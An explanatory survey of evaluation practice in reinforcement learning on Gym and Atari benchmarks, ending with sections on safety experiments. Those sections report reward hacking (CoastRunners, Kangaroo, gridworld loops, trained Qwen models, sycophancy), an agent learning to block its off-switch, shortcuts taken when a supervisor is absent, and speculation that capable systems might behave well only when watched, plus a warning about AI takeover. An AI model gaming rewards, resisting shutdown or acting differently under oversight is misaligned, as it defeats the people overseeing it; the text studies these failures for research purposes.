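Researchers evaluate only a handful of runs per task partly for practical reasons. Google's *RLiable* (2021) traces the habit to the arrival of benchmarks that need a lot of computing power, beginning with the Arcade Learning Environment.

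The number of seeds in recent papers varies widely. *RL-IF* (2026), on tracing the influence of training data, used at least three per experiment. *CRAX* used ten for its main results. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) used 50 paired seeds and calculated its intervals from the paired differences. These examples don't establish what is typical.

Advice on how many seeds to use varies just as much. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls a result from one seed "an anecdote". *Reliable evaluation in reinforcement learning*, a set of lecture slides from the Paris robotics institute ISIR, states that 15 seeds are generally enough and describes AdaStop, a procedure that adds seeds one at a time until the difference between algorithms is settled. *Position* (2024), on the limits of benchmarking, concludes that reliably identifying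 the best algorithm can take hundreds to thousands of seeds per task.

The formula for statistical power reconciles most of this advice. Detecting a gap of one standard deviation takes about 16 runs per method, and detecting a gap of a tenth of a standard deviation takes about 1,570. Fifteen runs are therefore enough to detect a large improvement but far too few to rank several good methods that are close together.

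Patterson and colleagues don't accept a lack of computing power as an excuse for too few runs. They write that a laboratory that can afford only one rat has to do different research. In reinforcement learning, that can mean using a task as small as CartPole.

### What a report must state

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) sets a minimum of the number of runs, the seeds, the hardware, the tuning procedure for all methods, and the code. With the recommendations of Henderson and colleagues and Patterson and colleagues, a report on a Gym task should state:

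- the exact version of the task, with any change to its reward, time limit or ending
- the number of runs per method, how the researchers chose the seeds, and the reason for leaving out any run
- every hyperparameter, the values tried, and the tuning each baseline received
- the code, the software versions and the hardware
- the number of training steps, and whether the score comes from training or from separate test episodes
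- what the error bars mean, and the size of the difference between methods with its confidence interval

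## Ranking methods across the Atari games and claims of human-level play

Atari papers usually compare methods on 26 to 57 games, rather than on one task such as HalfCheetah, and report a single number for the whole set. The ranking then depends on how the researchers calculate that number and which games they include, as well as on the number of runs.

### From dozens of games to one number

Researchers first convert each game's score to a human-normalised score (0 for random play, 1 for the reference human) and then combine the results. Suppose an agent gets these normalised scores on eight games:

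0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 1.1, 2.3, 5, 40

The eight scores sum to 50, so their mean is 50 / 8 = 6.25. The median is 1.0, halfway between the two middle scores, 0.9 and 1.1. The interquartile mean leaves out the two lowest and two highest scores and averages the other four, (0.5 + 0.9 + 1.1 + 2.3) / 4 = 1.2. The optimality gap, the average shortfall from 1, is (1 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 8 = 0.3.

A paper could therefore describe this agent as six times as good as a human or as about equal to one. The next table shows how each summary changes with the scores.

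| Summary | Original scores | Best game rises from 40 to 80 | Three worst games all fall to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.25 | 11.25 | 6.16 |
| Median | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Interquartile mean | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.08 |
| Optimality gap (lower is better) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.39 |

The mean mostly reflects one game, which supplies 40 of the 50 points. The median depends only on the two middle scores here, so an agent can fail at almost half the games without lowering it. The interquartile mean uses the middle half of the scores and leaves out the worst quarter. On a set of 57 games, an agent that failed completely at 14 could have the same interquartile mean as one that was only poor at them. The optimality gap includes those failures, but it doesn't count any performance above human level.

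### Rankings from a handful of runs

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, examined the 26-game Atari 100k benchmark. Most published results on it came from three or five runs per game. The team ran five methods 100 times each, then repeatedly sampled smaller sets of those runs to see what a paper with few runs might have reported. Two of the methods, DER and OTR, are versions of Rainbow adapted to limited training data. DrQ randomly alters the training images, while CURL and SPR give the network a second learning task.

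The medians varied so much that the published order could easily be wrong. For example, DER may be better than OTR, although its published median was lower. Medians from few runs are also biased. SPR's expected median differed by 0.03 between five runs and 100 runs, which is more than a third of its 0.08 lead over DrQ.

To find out how many runs a median needs, Agarwal and colleagues compared SPR with a copy whose scores they had raised by a fixed percentage. Detecting a 25% improvement took 25 runs per game, and a 10% improvement took 100. Even with no increase, the medians of two sets of 100 runs per game could differ by 20%. Few laboratories have the computing power for that many runs on the full benchmark. Five runs on each of more than 50 games, at the standard training length, take over 1,000 days on one graphics processor.

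Some of the published differences between methods came from how researchers measured the score. CURL's evaluation resembled reporting the best score reached during training instead of the final score. When Agarwal and colleagues evaluated DER the same way, it scored far above CURL's published results.

The same problems appeared outside the small-budget benchmark. At 200 million frames, the uncertainty intervals of C51 and DQN with a newer optimiser overlapped a lot, although researchers had considered C51 much better. On Procgen, several claimed improvements had only a 50% to 70% chance of beating the older method on a randomly chosen game. Overlapping intervals don't prove that two methods are equal, so Agarwal and colleagues advise calculating an interval for the difference between them.

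Their main recommendation is to replace the single number with an interval, using a stratified bootstrap:

1. For each game, draw as many runs as the experiment had, at random and with repeats allowed.
2. Calculate the summary, such as the interquartile mean, from all the drawn scores together.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Pooling the games helps because 10 runs on 26 games give 260 scores. The interquartile mean drops the lowest 65 and the highest 65 and averages the other 130, and its confidence intervals are much narrower than the median's. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend publishing every run and plotting a performance profile, which shows the fraction of runs that exceed each score. In the eight-game example, half the scores are above 1 and a quarter are above 3.

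They advise against significance tests, which Colas and colleagues had recommended, because a test gives a yes-or-no result and people often read "not significant" as "no difference". Both groups say more runs are needed.

The bootstrap can't make up for too few runs. Agarwal and colleagues found that its intervals were reliable with ten runs but too narrow with three. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) uses the procedure with 50,000 repetitions but only three runs for each of 56 games, so its intervals may be too narrow.

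### Which games, and with which settings

The bootstrap resamples the runs but keeps the same games, so its interval reflects only the variation between training runs on those games. Another set of games could give a different ranking.

Castro tested whether the choice of Atari games affects how DQN and Rainbow rank. He ran each method five times per game and calculated interquartile means with bootstrap intervals for several subsets of the games. The ranking could change dramatically depending on the subset. Researchers often use a subset to save computing time, and different papers use different ones.

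Castro recommends tuning a method on one set of games and comparing it with others on a separate set, as researchers once did more often. He also wants them to analyse results game by game and rely less on aggregates. But testing at the 5% level on each of 57 games would produce about three significant differences between identical methods.

Settings of the game software can matter as much as the choice of games. Besides frame skipping and stacking, Castro varied two others in his DQN experiments, and both had a large effect on some scores:

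- **The action set.** The Atari joystick and button allow 18 combinations, but many do the same thing in a given game. Phoenix, a space shooter, needs only eight. Most libraries offer the agent the shorter list by default.
- **Lost lives.** In games with several lives, the software can end the training episode at the first lost life or only when the game is over. Ending it early teaches the agent that nothing after a death has any value, so it learns to avoid dying.

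The second setting is off by default in Gymnasium and in Dopamine, and on by default in CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3, two popular collections of ready-made algorithms. Researchers who accept the defaults of different libraries can therefore train on different tasks with the same name.

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, measured the combined effect of such choices on Rainbow by using sticky actions, offering all 18 actions and ending episodes only when the game was over. On a scale where the human world record is 100%, Rainbow's median dropped from the published 4.20% to 2.61%. That drop of 1.59 points is almost as large as the 1.8-point gap between DQN and Rainbow when both train under the same rules. Toromanoff and colleagues were able to run most of the games only once, so the exact figures are uncertain.

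### SimPLe and the retuned Rainbow

In 2019 a model-based method called SimPLe appeared to learn Atari games from far less play than Rainbow. SimPLe learns to predict a game's next screens and trains its policy on those predictions. After 100,000 interactions it scored higher than Rainbow on most of the 26 games that later became the Atari 100k benchmark.

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019), the paper that introduced SimPLe, reports tuning three of Rainbow's hyperparameters for small amounts of data, but only on Pong and in runs of a million interactions, ten times the length of the comparison. The best values were Rainbow's usual ones, which suit long training. With them, Rainbow began learning only after 20,000 steps of play and then updated its network every fourth step. In a run of 100,000 steps, it therefore used a fifth of the run before the first update and made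 only about 20,000 updates.

van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, changed three settings. Their Rainbow started learning after 1,600 steps, updated at every step, and used 20 steps of real rewards in each target instead of 3. It matched SimPLe's median after 70,000 interactions, had a median about 25% higher after 100,000, and won on 17 of the 26 games. It also needed less computation, learning from 3.2 million replayed records against SimPLe's 15.2 million simulated ones.

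Van Hasselt and colleagues had expected a result like this, because a replay memory stores what really happened. If SimPLe's model were perfect and started from situations the agent had already visited, it would mostly reproduce that information. An imperfect model adds errors. They think learned models are more useful for planning the next move, which a replay memory can't do.

A second retuned version, OTRainbow, matched SimPLe in *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency* (2020) with about a quarter as many network updates. The full version of SimPLe took more than three weeks to train on 100,000 interactions.

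The 25% lead is not strong evidence that Rainbow is better than SimPLe, because van Hasselt and colleagues used five runs and Agarwal and colleagues later needed 25 runs to detect a difference of that size. But the two results together are good evidence that SimPLe's original advantage came largely from Rainbow's settings.

### A ranking from one budget used at another

Retuning solves only part of the problem. The SimPLe paper chose Rainbow as its baseline because Rainbow was among the best methods at 200 million frames, and later papers on small budgets made the same choice. Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, argues that how methods rank at 200 million frames does not predict how they rank at 100,000 interactions.

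Korkmaz trained seven algorithms on both budgets. QR-DQN, IQN and C51 estimate the whole range of likely returns, and all three do well with long training. The dueling network, an older design, separately estimates how good a situation is and how much each action adds. The table gives human-normalised scores for five of the algorithms after 100,000 interactions.

| Algorithm | Median | Mean | 20th percentile |
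|---|---|---|---|
| Dueling network | 0.230 | 0.292 | 0.076 |
| C51 | 0.094 | 0.311 | 0.027 |
| Double DQN | 0.092 | 0.317 | 0.034 |
| IQN | 0.053 | 0.205 | 0.009 |
| DQN | 0.048 | 0.154 | 0.003 |

The dueling network's median is more than twice that of any other algorithm. This matters for DrQ because it builds on the dueling network, but its inventors compared it with versions of Rainbow, reporting an 82% gain over DER. Korkmaz found that DrQ gained only 11% over the plain dueling network, and a later re-implementation of DrQ did worse than it.

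The table also weakens this argument, because Double DQN and C51 have higher means than the dueling network. Another weakness is that Korkmaz gave the baselines the hyperparameters from the DrQ paper. DrQ includes a dueling network, so hyperparameters chosen for it may suit the dueling network better than the other algorithms. As with Rainbow and SimPLe, tuning each algorithm separately would make the comparison more convincing.

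Korkmaz also gives a theoretical reason why rankings can reverse. In a simplified setting with linear models, the total reward lost while learning over K episodes grows roughly as

d√K + √d · I · K

Here d is the number of features in the model, and I measures how poorly those features can represent the true values. A larger model has a higher d and usually a lower I. The first term comes from having to learn many weights and is larger early on, while the second comes from the model's limitations and is larger later.

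Under the formula, a large model with d = 100 and I = 0.001 has lost about 10,100 after 10,000 episodes, while a small one with d = 25 and I = 0.02 has lost 3,500. After 10 million episodes, the large model has lost about 416,000 and the small one 1,079,000. The formula describes the worst case for linear models and leaves out constant factors. It proves that such reversals can happen, but the evidence that they happen on Atari comes from the experiments.

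The benchmark may favour some methods. According to Korkmaz, SimPLe's developers chose the 26 games from those on which SimPLe or Rainbow did relatively well. Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, say that such a small budget encourages researchers to focus on games that need little exploration.

### What "superhuman" means on Atari

Papers often call an agent superhuman when its normalised score passes 100%. That mark is usually the score of the games tester from the 2015 DQN paper, whose skill varied greatly from game to game. In Skiing, the tester scored −4,337, random play scores −17,098 and the best possible score is −3,272, so perfect play gives a normalised score of only 108%. In many other games, good players score far more than the tester did.

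Toromanoff and colleagues collected the human world records for 58 games and put them on the same scale. The records averaged 99,300%, or about 1,000 times as far above random play as the tester's scores. A few enormous records raise that average, and the median record was 4,400%. Rainbow's published results had a median of about 200% on this scale. With the world record as 100% instead of the tester's score, its median was about 4%, and it beat the record in two games.

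World records are a harsh standard because a record is the best attempt by any of many players, while an agent's score is an average. People also set records in sessions of several hours, whereas researchers usually stopped agents after 30 minutes or even 5. In Atlantis and Enduro, a trained agent hardly ever loses, so its score depends mostly on how long researchers let it play.

To remove this handicap, Toromanoff and colleagues let games run for up to 100 hours unless the agent went five minutes without a reward. Rainbow's median rose only from 2.61% to 2.83% of the record, and it beat three records instead of one. The time limit therefore explains very little of the gap.

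### Agent57 and its successors

By 2019 the best agents scored far above the human tester on most games but could not learn some games at all. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presented the first agent to beat the tester on all 57 games of the standard set.

The hardest games had been those where rewards are difficult to find and those where they come late. In games of the first kind, such as Montezuma's Revenge, Agent57 gives itself an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. In Skiing, which is of the second kind, the agent learns only at the end of a run that missing a gate added five seconds to its time. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty 1,000 decisions away has almost no weight, but with 0.9999 it keeps about 90% of its weight.

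No single setting suited every game, so Agent57 learns 32 policies with different discount factors and different weights on novelty. A separate program tracks which policies have been scoring well and chooses one for each episode.

The comparison with MuZero, which learns a model of the game and searches ahead, shows how much the choice of summary matters.

| Summary over 57 games | Agent57 | MuZero |
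|---|---|---|
| Games above the human reference | 57 | 51 |
| Mean | 4,766% | 5,662% |
| Median | 1,933% | 2,382% |
| Mean with each game capped at 100% | 100% | 90% |
| 5th percentile | 117% | 0.03% |

MuZero has the higher mean and median, partly because it scored 27,469% in Beam Rider, but it did no better than random play in Venture. Neither agent is better on every measure, because very high scores in a few games can raise the mean, while the capped mean depends on competence in every game.

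Agent57 passed the human tester on 51 games within 5 billion frames, but it needed 78 billion frames on Skiing, or about 41 years of continuous play. Its published scores also somewhat overstate its performance, because each is the highest point that the average across runs reached during training.

Kapturowski and colleagues used an agent called MEME to reduce the experience needed to 390 million frames, or about 75 days of play. It got similar results with sticky actions. They tuned its hyperparameters on eight of the 57 games, including Skiing, Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, so the results on those games are weaker evidence that the method would work on new ones. MEME also trains a separate network for each game, so "human-level on 57 games" describes the learning method rather than any single trained network.

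*Learnable Behavior Control* (Fan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) later reported an agent that passed 24 world records within a billion frames. Its mean score was 10,078% on the tester's scale, about 100 times the tester's own, but it did not pass most of the records.

### Whether Atari is saturated

The number of games on which an agent beats the human tester has not separated good methods from better ones since 2020, when Agent57 beat the tester on all 57. Other measures still can, such as how much play an agent needs and how far its scores are from the best human scores.

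Methods also still score differently on the hard games. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) studies ten of these games where progress has been slow. Its agent, Wayfarer, discovers skills that last many steps, such as crossing a room, and chooses among them as if each were a single action. Wayfarer got the best results so far among agents that learn from one copy of the game at a time, with the largest gains in games such as Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. That group excludes Agent57 and MEME, which collect experience from many copies in parallel.

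Castro accepts that Atari may have outlived its usefulness if the goal is only to play the games well. He thinks it remains useful for learning why algorithms work, because researchers know the games well enough to spot odd results, and because professional designers made them for people to enjoy, not to suit a learning algorithm. Researchers can also extend the benchmark without starting again, for example by hiding parts of the screen, adding players or replacing the fixed joystick positions with continuous movement.

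This argument is stronger for experiments that change one thing and explain the result than for another comparison of averages. Castro also does not discuss a disadvantage of Atari's age. Researchers have tuned methods on these games for more than a decade, so even a method that is new to a game may use settings that earlier work chose for that game.

Atari is also becoming a test for language models, and the old difficulties remain. *AtariBench* (2026) uses Gymnasium to test models that read images and text on 20 games, pausing the game while the model produces a response. In some games, if losing a life ends the episode, adding a short instruction to survive can change both the episode's length and its score.

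*Code to Control* (2026) has a language model write and revise a program that plays the game. The programs beat PPO on all six Atari games tested, but PPO had trained for only 100,000 steps. PPO discards its experience after a few updates, so it makes poor use of so few steps. The result is good evidence that language models can write working controllers from little play. A comparison with a method designed for short training runs, such as a retuned Rainbow, would better show how efficiently they learn.

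## Safety experiments on Gym tasks: human feedback, altered images and costs for unsafe acts

The Atari rankings use the game's own score as the goal. Safety researchers have used the same tasks to study what an agent does when the reward is missing or wrong, or when someone alters the screen images it receives.

### Learning a reward from people's choices

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents on Gym's Atari games and simulated robots without giving them the reward. The agents learned the goal from people who watched pairs of clips of the agents' behavior, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better clip in each pair.

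Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent plays, and a standard policy-gradient algorithm trains it to earn more predicted reward.
2. The program picks pairs of clips from the agent's play and shows them to a person.
3. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict rewards that agree with the person's choices.

The reward model r̂ gives a number for each step of a clip. If R₁ and R₂ are the sums of those numbers over the two clips, the predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

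P₁ = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Training adjusts r̂ to make this loss as small as possible over all the comparisons so far:

loss = −Σ [ μ₁ log P₁ + μ₂ log P₂ ]

Here P₂ is 1 − P₁, and μ₁ is 1 if the person chose clip 1, 0 if they chose clip 2, and 0.5 if they called it a tie (μ₂ is 1 − μ₁). Suppose R₁ is 2 and R₂ is 1. Then P₁ is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31 if the person chose clip 1 and 1.31 if they chose clip 2. Chess ratings work in much the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which limits how much a single careless choice can distort the model.

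In Gym's robot tasks, an episode can end when the robot falls, so the agent can learn that falling is bad even if it never sees a reward. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" removed this hidden help by replacing the endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn about from the comparisons.

With 700 comparisons, the agents came close to the performance of agents trained on the real reward on eight simulated robot tasks. Atari needed more, and the team collected 5,500 human comparisons per game. They also ran tests with synthetic comparisons, in which a program always preferred the clip with the higher real score.

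| Game | Result compared with training on the real score |
|---|---|
| Pong, Beam Rider | About as good, or close, with 3,300 synthetic comparisons |
| Seaquest | Near the same level in the end, but slower, with synthetic comparisons |
| Q\*bert | The same with synthetic comparisons, but human ones never got the agent past the first level |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | Clear improvement, but never as good |
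| Enduro (car racing) | Better with human comparisons |

On most games, training with human comparisons worked as well as training with the same number of synthetic ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as training with 40% fewer synthetic ones. Each human result comes from a single run, so the differences between games could partly be luck. A plausible explanation for the Enduro result is that people rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car, while the game gives points only for overtaking.

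The method is most useful for tasks that have no reward function. Hopper learned to do backflips and land upright each time from 900 comparisons in less than an hour. HalfCheetah learned to run on one leg from another 800. Members of the team gave this feedback themselves, and the evidence that the agents succeeded is video because there was no score to check.

When the team collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. The reward model had learned only part of the goal, and the agent maximised that part. The team prevented this by asking for new comparisons as the agent improved.

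### What language models confirmed

Chatbot developers adopted the procedure under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), asking people to compare two written answers instead of two clips. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, credits Christiano with inventing it. RLHF's use in chatbots confirmed that people's comparisons can train a large network to do a task for which nobody can write a reward function.

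Language models also exploit flawed rewards, much as the Pong agent exploited a partial one. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) describes how they learn to exploit errors in the reward model, earning high reward for incoherent or undesirable text. The paper cites the sycophancy of OpenAI's chat models, which OpenAI discussed publicly in 2025, as an example of a lasting problem.

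The 2017 experiments do not establish whether people can give reliable feedback on work that is hard to judge. A person can see in two seconds who is winning a Pong rally, but Christiano and colleagues suspected that the short clips of Q\*bert confused the raters. Errors are much harder to spot in a long answer or a large computer program. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) combined comparisons with recordings of human play, but this too requires someone who can do the task or recognise when it has been done well.

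### Images altered to make an agent lose

Researchers already knew that tiny, carefully chosen changes to a photograph can make a neural network misclassify it. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) tested whether similar changes to game images can mislead a trained policy. The experiments used Pong and three other Atari games, with policies trained by DQN, TRPO and A3C (a policy-gradient method that learns from several copies of a game at once), and included only policies that played well.

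Every combination of game and algorithm tested was vulnerable. In many cases, changes too small for a person to see cut the score by half or more. In one Pong example, a DQN agent chose the right move on the original picture but missed the ball on the altered one. DQN's policies were generally the easiest to disrupt. Changes computed using one network also lowered the scores of other networks trained on the same game, though by less, so an attacker doesn't need a copy of the target.

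The smallest changes were smaller than one step between the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image file, so saving the picture would erase them. To use them, an attacker would have to alter the numbers between the screen and the network, which few attackers can do. Larger changes would survive saving. Huang and colleagues thought that paint on a road might one day mislead a self-driving car, but they ran no physical tests.

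*Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) independently reached the same conclusion with A3C agents on Pong. Researchers have since found that Atari agents also fail without an attacker. DQN, for example, failed in Boxing when its own boxer turned red, a colour nobody had chosen by studying the network. The computed changes therefore look like the extreme case of a general weakness, which is that a high score on the usual images is weak evidence of how an agent will perform on slightly different ones.

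### When the score is not the goal

In CoinRun and in Pong with a changed opponent, the reward was sound, but the agents learned an unintended behavior that also earned it. In other games, the reward itself is flawed.

Kangaroo is an Atari game in which a mother kangaroo climbs to the top floor to rescue her joey from monkeys. Delfosse and colleagues found that punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points in total than climbing, so agents tend to stay there and punch. These agents never complete the level, but their human-normalised scores look good and are treated as successes in an Atari average.

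Delfosse and colleagues added a reward based on the distance between the mother and the joey, and the agents then completed the level. This fix depends on someone reading the manual and noticing that the agent isn't doing what it describes. Arguably, the agents did nothing wrong, because the game's designers set the points and a person playing for a high score might punch monkeys too. If so, the mistake was made by the researchers who used the score to measure whether an agent can play the game.

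OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players earn points for hitting targets along the course, not for getting ahead. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, yet it scored 20% more than human players on average.

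The targets were a shaping reward, which pays an agent for progress on the way to a goal. DeepMind (2020) points out that shaping can change the best strategy unless it is potential-based. This means giving each state s a value Φ(s) and paying only for the change:

extra reward = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If γ is 1, the extra rewards on any path that returns to its starting point add up to zero, because later losses in Φ cancel every gain. Circling the lagoon would then earn no extra reward overall, whereas CoastRunners gave points for each hit and never subtracted them.

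A designer can avoid that error, but not the general problem. A stand-in reward is hackable if one policy can score higher than another on it but lower on the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* proves that, when every policy is allowed, including those that choose actions at random, a stand-in that ranks policies differently from the true reward is hackable unless either reward is constant. The proof shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them.

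### Gridworlds with a hidden second score

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built small tasks that deliberately produce the kind of failure that happened by accident in the boat race. Each task takes place on a grid of at most 10 by 10 cells. The agent sees the reward R, and the experimenter also records a performance function R\*, which measures what the designer really wanted.

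In four of the eight problems, R and R\* differ. The grid version of the boat race gives the agent 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile clockwise. An agent that steps on and off a single arrow enters it about 50 times in a 100-step episode and collects 150 points, the same as an agent that drives laps, but R\* counts only progress around the track. In another task, an agent earns points for every tomato plant that looks watered, and it can make them all look watered by putting a bucket over its head. In Absent Supervisor, the agent loses 30 points for taking a shortcut, but only in the half of episodes when a supervisor is present.

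Leike and colleagues trained Rainbow and A2C, a variant of A3C, for a million steps on each task. Both stepped back and forth in the boat race, took the shortcut when the supervisor was away, and used the bucket. In the off-switch task, A2C learned to press a button that stops people from interrupting it, while Rainbow ignored the button. This matched earlier theoretical predictions based on how each algorithm learns.

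In the other four problems, R equals R\*, and they test whether the agent copes with difficulties. When the safe path through a lava field moved by one cell, both agents failed badly, sometimes by running straight into the lava. In a task where the agent had to reach a goal without touching water, both learned the route but entered the water more than 100 times while learning it.

Whether the first four problems are fair is debatable. An agent that sees only R cannot tell that using the bucket is cheating, and Leike and colleagues accept that neither algorithm was designed to work this out. They reply that real reward functions will also leave things out, and that agents should follow the intention behind them. Ordinary training encourages robustness because robust agents earn more reward, but it does not correct a faulty reward.

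### Language models on the same grids

Çağatan and Zhao gave these grids to language models as text. The prompts listed the symbols on the grid and the possible moves, but not the goal or the reward, partly so that the models wouldn't recognise a known safety test.

In the boat race, GPT-5-mini drove for a while and then got stuck stepping on and off one arrow, even though it noted the repetition in its written reasoning. Çağatan and Zhao call this reward hacking, but the label is doubtful because GPT-5-mini averaged only 9 points of visible reward, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking averaged 24 by driving laps. It looks more like GPT-5-mini got confused. In Absent Supervisor, all four models took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there, so they weren't hiding it.

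In the off-switch task, Qwen3-235B-Thinking behaved safely by accident. It got a nearly perfect hidden score because it mistook the tile that shuts it down for an object to collect and walked into it. A developer who looked only at the score would have concluded that the model accepts being switched off.

The training experiments are stronger evidence. Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, directly on the visible reward. Before training, the models did badly on both scores, with no such gap between them. After training, the two larger models averaged about 22 points of visible reward in the boat race and close to 0 on the hidden score, because they had learned to repeat the loop. In Absent Supervisor, prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed the same kind of failure, and a longer memory of past moves didn't help.

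Their explanation is that a language model is competent enough from the start to find the nearest reward, so it never tries the lap that would have raised both scores. Rainbow had the opposite problem, since it could find rewards only by chance through random moves. Failures that look the same on a grid can therefore have different causes in different systems, and a remedy that works for one may not work for another.

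### Safety Gym and its separate cost signal

In the gridworlds, the agent never sees the safety score. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, took a different approach with Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019. At every step the agent receives a reward for the task and, separately, a cost of 1 if it did something unsafe. The goal is

maximise E[ Σ rₜ ], subject to E[ Σ cₜ ] ≤ d

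where rₜ and cₜ are the reward and cost at step t, and d is the total cost per episode that the designer will accept.

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) explains the advantage with a self-driving car that earns money for trips and pays a fine for collisions. With an ordinary reward, the designer has to guess the fine in advance, and if trips pay well enough the car may find it worthwhile to crash. With a constraint, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate and the algorithm adjusts the fine. Lagrangian methods do this by maximising

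E[ Σ rₜ ] − λ ( E[ Σ cₜ ] − d )

The fine λ rises while the agent is over the limit and falls, though never below zero, while it is under.

Safety Gym has 18 tasks, which combine three simulated robots, three objectives and two levels of difficulty. The robots move to a goal, press buttons or push a box among hazards, fragile vases and moving obstacles. The layout changes in every episode, so an agent can't memorise a safe route as it could in a fixed Atari game.

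The table shows averages over the 18 tasks, with three seeds each, scaled so that ordinary PPO is 1. CPO (constrained policy optimisation) is an earlier algorithm that recalculates the penalty at every update.

| Algorithm | Reward | Cost above the limit | Cost rate over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| PPO with Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
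| TRPO with Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

TRPO has the highest reward and the most cost above the limit, so a ranking by reward alone would put the least safe method first. The Lagrangian versions almost met the limit but lost two-thirds or more of the reward. Some of that loss may be unavoidable, because part of PPO's reward came from driving through hazards. Three seeds are too few to rank the two Lagrangian versions, but both kept to the limit much better than CPO, which reverses an earlier result that favoured CPO.

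The constraint applies to the average cost per episode, so an agent can satisfy it and still far exceed the limit in some episodes. With a limit of 25, an agent that incurs no cost in nine episodes and 200 in the tenth averages 20 and passes. That may be acceptable if the cost comes from bumping into vases, but not if it comes from hitting people. Ray and colleagues mention stricter constraints, such as limits on the worst outcomes, but their benchmark results use the average.

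A more basic criticism is that somebody still has to write the cost function, so constraints may only move the problem of specifying what people want. Ray and colleagues answered that people's comparisons could train a cost function as well as a reward function. They also argued that a rule such as "do not physically strike a human" applies to any job, while a reward for assembling one product is of little use for the next. This is a reasonable argument for keeping costs separate from rewards, but they only conjectured that rules would transfer between tasks and didn't test it.

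### Safety-Gymnasium and later benchmarks

Safety Gym soon became one of the most popular benchmarks of its kind, according to the survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022), but it depended on a physics package that stopped receiving updates after 2021. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, rebuilt it on Gymnasium and tested 16 algorithms on 54 tasks. They added tasks with several robots and tasks where the agent sees only camera images. One group of tasks limits the speed of simulated runners. Both reward and cost rise with speed, so the cost helps distinguish careful runners from reckless ones.

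Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) added constraints and repeatable disturbances to Gym's interface in *safe-control-gym*, so that researchers can compare learning programs with conventional controllers. *GUARD* (2023) builds on Safety Gym.

Ray and colleagues included the cost rate over all of training in their table because they wanted to know how much harm an agent does while it learns. However, *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that many benchmark studies compare only the reward and cost of the final policy. This is sensible for an agent trained in a simulator, where nobody is hurt. But when an agent learns on a real machine, as the joystick robot did, a safe final policy doesn't undo the damage done in training.

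### What a pass and a failure are worth

The argument for small tasks is that researchers can study how a failure works at low cost, before it matters. The boat race dates from 2016 and Pong's endless rallies from 2017, years before the same kind of behaviour became a practical problem in language models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that recent frontier models were reward hacking. Çağatan and Zhao point out that researchers usually discover such cases after the fact, in systems too large and too tightly controlled for outsiders to retrain. In a grid task, an experimenter knows the true score and can change one thing at a time. Leike and colleagues call their tasks minimal safety checks, because an algorithm that misbehaves in them is unlikely to behave well where mistakes do real harm.

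The case against relying on them is that a pass is weak evidence of safety. Leike and colleagues themselves accept that tests can reveal a problem but can never show that there isn't one. As an invented example, suppose a dangerous system passes a small test 90% of the time, a safe one passes 99% of the time, and the two are equally likely before the test. A failure raises the probability that the system is dangerous from 50% to 91%, while a pass lowers it only to 48%.

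For capable systems, a pass may be even weaker evidence of safety. A small agent fails the Absent Supervisor task openly because it can't disguise its behaviour. A more capable one might recognise a well-known test, or behave well only when it thinks someone is watching.

A failure such as GPT-5-mini's loop is evidence that a mechanism exists, but the mechanism may be rare or easily corrected in larger systems.

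At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", as Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless*. By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, covered the lectures for Forbes Australia. Part of Christiano's concern is that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading.

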